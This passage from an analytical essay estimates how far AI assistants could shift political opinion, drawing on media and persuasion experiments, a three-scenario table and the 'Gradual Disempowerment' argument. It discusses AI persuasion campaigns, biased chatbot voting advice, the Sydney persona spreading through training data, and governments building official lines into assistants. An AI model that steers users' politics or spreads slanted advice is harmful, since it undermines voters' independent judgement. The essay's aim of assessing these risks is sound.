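In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 strongly partisan, regular viewers of Fox News and paid a random group of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. The paid group became 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long COVID and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Most went back to Fox News after the payments ended, and the effects had largely disappeared two months later.

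Experiments on social media found much smaller effects. During the 2020 election, academics and Meta randomly changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram for three months. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. In another of these experiments, Guess, Malhotra, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from Facebook users' feeds, which reduced the political news they saw but did not detectably change their opinions.

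The two bodies of evidence probably differ because Fox News pushed its viewers towards one side. The social media experiments changed the order or mixture of posts, most of them from sources the users had chosen, without pushing everyone in the same direction. An everyday assistant that leaned consistently would resemble Fox News in this respect, but like a social media feed, it would mostly deal with things other than politics, so its users would get less political content than Fox News viewers do. The feed experiments also lasted only three months, and they changed the feeds of individuals while their friends' feeds stayed the same.

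### What the conversation replaces

An assistant's effect on a population also depends on what its users would have done otherwise. Potter and colleagues compared a conversation with writing down one's own thoughts, but a person without a chatbot would more often search the web, read a newspaper, ask a friend or not look into the matter at all. Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues on the 2026 study of expert persuaders make a related point, that any benefit from AI persuasion depends on the persuasion people would have met without it.

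Suppose a voter would have watched a programme that moves viewers 2 points to the right, but instead asks an assistant whose answers move her 1 point to the left. She ends up 3 points further left than she would have been. If the assistant instead replaces a newspaper that also moves readers 1 point to the left, the switch makes no difference to her views, although an experiment with an unrelated control would still measure a 1-point effect from the assistant.

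AI assistants are more likely to replace web search than anything else, and the two seem about equally good for learning facts. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, talking to an AI about political issues increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did (Luettgau et al., 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). This makes it less likely that replacing search with chatbots will misinform voters, but their opinions could still shift, because an accurate selection of facts can favour one side.

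Assistants could also change the sources they compete with. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose between an AI's summary and content from producers with their own aims. When the AI gives balanced information, the producers who remain may gain by becoming more polarised. An assistant could then make its own users' views more moderate while making the news around them more extreme. Nobody has yet measured this effect.

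### Three scenarios

The table applies the formula for population shift to a texting campaign, to people who consult a chatbot about an election, and to an assistant that leans the same way for two years. It marks each input as measured or guessed. All three estimates assume that an effect in ordinary life is half as large as in a survey. That fraction is a guess, set higher than the experts' median of 14% for advertisements because people who type replies are paying some attention.

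| Input | Texting campaign | Election queries | Daily assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.2% (measured, replies to one firm's texts) | 13% (measured, Britain 2024) | 17% (half measured, half guessed) |
| Effect of one conversation | 5 points (measured, Canada and Poland) | 1.9 points (measured, Potter and colleagues) | 3.5 points (measured, policy issues) |
| Share surviving outside a survey | 50% (guessed) | 50% (guessed) | 50% (guessed) |
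| Fading and build-up | 40% left after a month (measured, policies) | No fading before the vote (guessed) | 1.7 to 4.6 times one conversation (guessed) |
| Opposing messages | An equal rival (guessed) | None (guessed) | None (guessed) |
| Population shift | 0.01 points, or zero after the rival's effect | 0.1 points | 0.5 to 1.4 points |

For the texting campaign, 1.2% × 5 × 50% × 40% gives a shift of 0.012 points on a 0–100 scale of preference between two candidates. The Canadian and Polish bots each shifted stated vote choices by about 4.5 percentage points. With that effect and the same 50% and 40% factors, a campaign with a million voters on its list would converse with 12,000 of them and end up switching about 110 to its side. An equally active rival would win back as many. Even if the guesses were off by a factor of ten, the shift would be too small to matter except in the closest contests.

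The reach for election queries comes from Luettgau and colleagues' survey, in which 13% of eligible British voters said they had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. Fewer people ask outright how to vote. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that before local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so. The effect is the average across the three models in Potter and colleagues' experiment. The shift of about a tenth of a point assumes that every assistant leans the same way. If assistants mostly mirrored their users, the shift would be closer to zero.

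Direct voting advice could have a larger effect, because the person has asked for a decision. One in ten Dutch citizens said they planned to use a chatbot for voting advice in the October 2025 parliamentary election. According to Erikson, the Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. If one in five of those planning to use a chatbot followed advice they would not otherwise have taken, 2% of votes would move, which is about three of the parliament's 150 seats. The one in five is a guess, and the estimate of seats is proportional to it. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026.

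The scenario for the daily assistant relies on the most guesses. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites a Reuters survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% of respondents between 2024 and 2025. The scenario assumes that half of these users have one conversation a month on the same political subject. The 3.5 figure is a change in the percentage of people on the model's side, so the result is in percentage points of support. After 24 monthly conversations, the accumulated effect is 1.7 times that of one conversation if 40% of each conversation's effect survives from one month to the next, or 4.6 times if 14% is permanent and later conversations are as persuasive as the first.

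With those inputs, the shift after two years is between 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for the early years of Fox News overlaps this range. If only 14% of the survey effect carried over to ordinary life, the shift would be 0.1 to 0.4 points. If 80% of people talked politics with the assistant every month, it would be 2.3 to 6.4 points. The upper figures assume that the assistant always has something new and persuasive to say on one subject, which is doubtful. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

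The share of people an assistant reaches limits how far it can shift a population's average opinion. If it talked to 17% of the population, it would have to move its users by 59 points, and the change would have to last, to shift the average by 10 points. No experiment on ordinary political opinions has produced a change close to that, even for a few minutes. If it reached 80%, a lasting change of 12.5 points would be enough. The chatbots in the British experiments had an immediate effect of about that size, but they were instructed to persuade, and only a seventh of the effect remained after ten months.

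Politicians could also organise opposition to assistants they consider biased. Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke" AI in federal agencies. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about the politics of language models. If party leaders convince their supporters that assistants are biased against them, those supporters will discount what the assistants tell them and may switch to one that shares their politics. Politically biased assistants would then become more like partisan television channels, each with its own audience.

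### Changing the culture instead of persuading individuals

The formula counts only people who have talked to an AI. Preferences also come from parents, schools, films, religions and friends, and AI could change these influences without arguing with anybody. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, each of which looks sensible, without any AI system seizing power.

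Their argument about culture takes an evolutionary view. Beliefs, customs, values and works of art compete for people's attention, and those that people copy survive. Some spread because they are useful, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have depended on people to survive and spread. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

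AI could remove that limit if it came to write, select, distribute and even consume much of the culture. Ideas that AI systems process and pass on easily would then spread even if people gained nothing from them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later training data, and other companies' models could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

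Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt AI in their cultural lives because it cheaply offers patience, affection and personal attention that other people can't always give. Refusing it would put people at a disadvantage once their friends and workplaces depended on it. They also fear that AI will produce new kinds of persuasive content faster than societies learn to resist them. In the milder version of their scenario, human culture flourishes but has little influence on society's direction. In the extreme version, most cultural activity takes place between machines, and people can neither understand it nor benefit from it.

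This matters because, as they point out, culture shapes what people want as well as expressing it. A population could come to want different things without anyone noticing a change imposed from outside. People couldn't rely on other institutions to correct this. A government with the power to protect people from a harmful culture would also have more power over their beliefs, and voters whose values had changed might elect a different kind of government.

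The persuasion experiments can't confirm or refute this argument, because they measure whether one conversation moves one person towards a chosen position. Small and fading effects are only weak evidence against it, since culture can also change through what people see every day and what children grow up with. But the effects of such influences are hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms and historical parallels, but don't estimate how fast preferences would change or how much of the change AI would cause. Preferences change over generations anyway, and people who grow up with the new ones may endorse them.

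*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while human institutions weaken. This assumption is questionable because AI development depends on those institutions for money, electricity, chips and public order, so progress might also slow if they deteriorated badly. The objection is weaker against the milder scenario, in which the economy prospers but people lose influence over it.

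Political scientists who study persuasion doubt that AI will transform opinion even in ordinary politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and argues against that alarm. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez predict that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. That prediction fits the history of campaigns and the results of the feed experiments, but it fits Fox News less well, since a minority audience was enough to move the national vote.

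The four make an exception for governments that control the development of AI, which could build their preferred account of events into the technology. A small number of companies already supply most of the assistants in use, and the methods that make an assistant helpful and harmless can also make it avoid a subject or repeat an official line. A government could combine such an assistant with control of newspapers, television and schools, leaving users no other source to return to. In Broockman and Kalla's experiment, by contrast, viewers went back to Fox News within weeks, and their opinions reverted.
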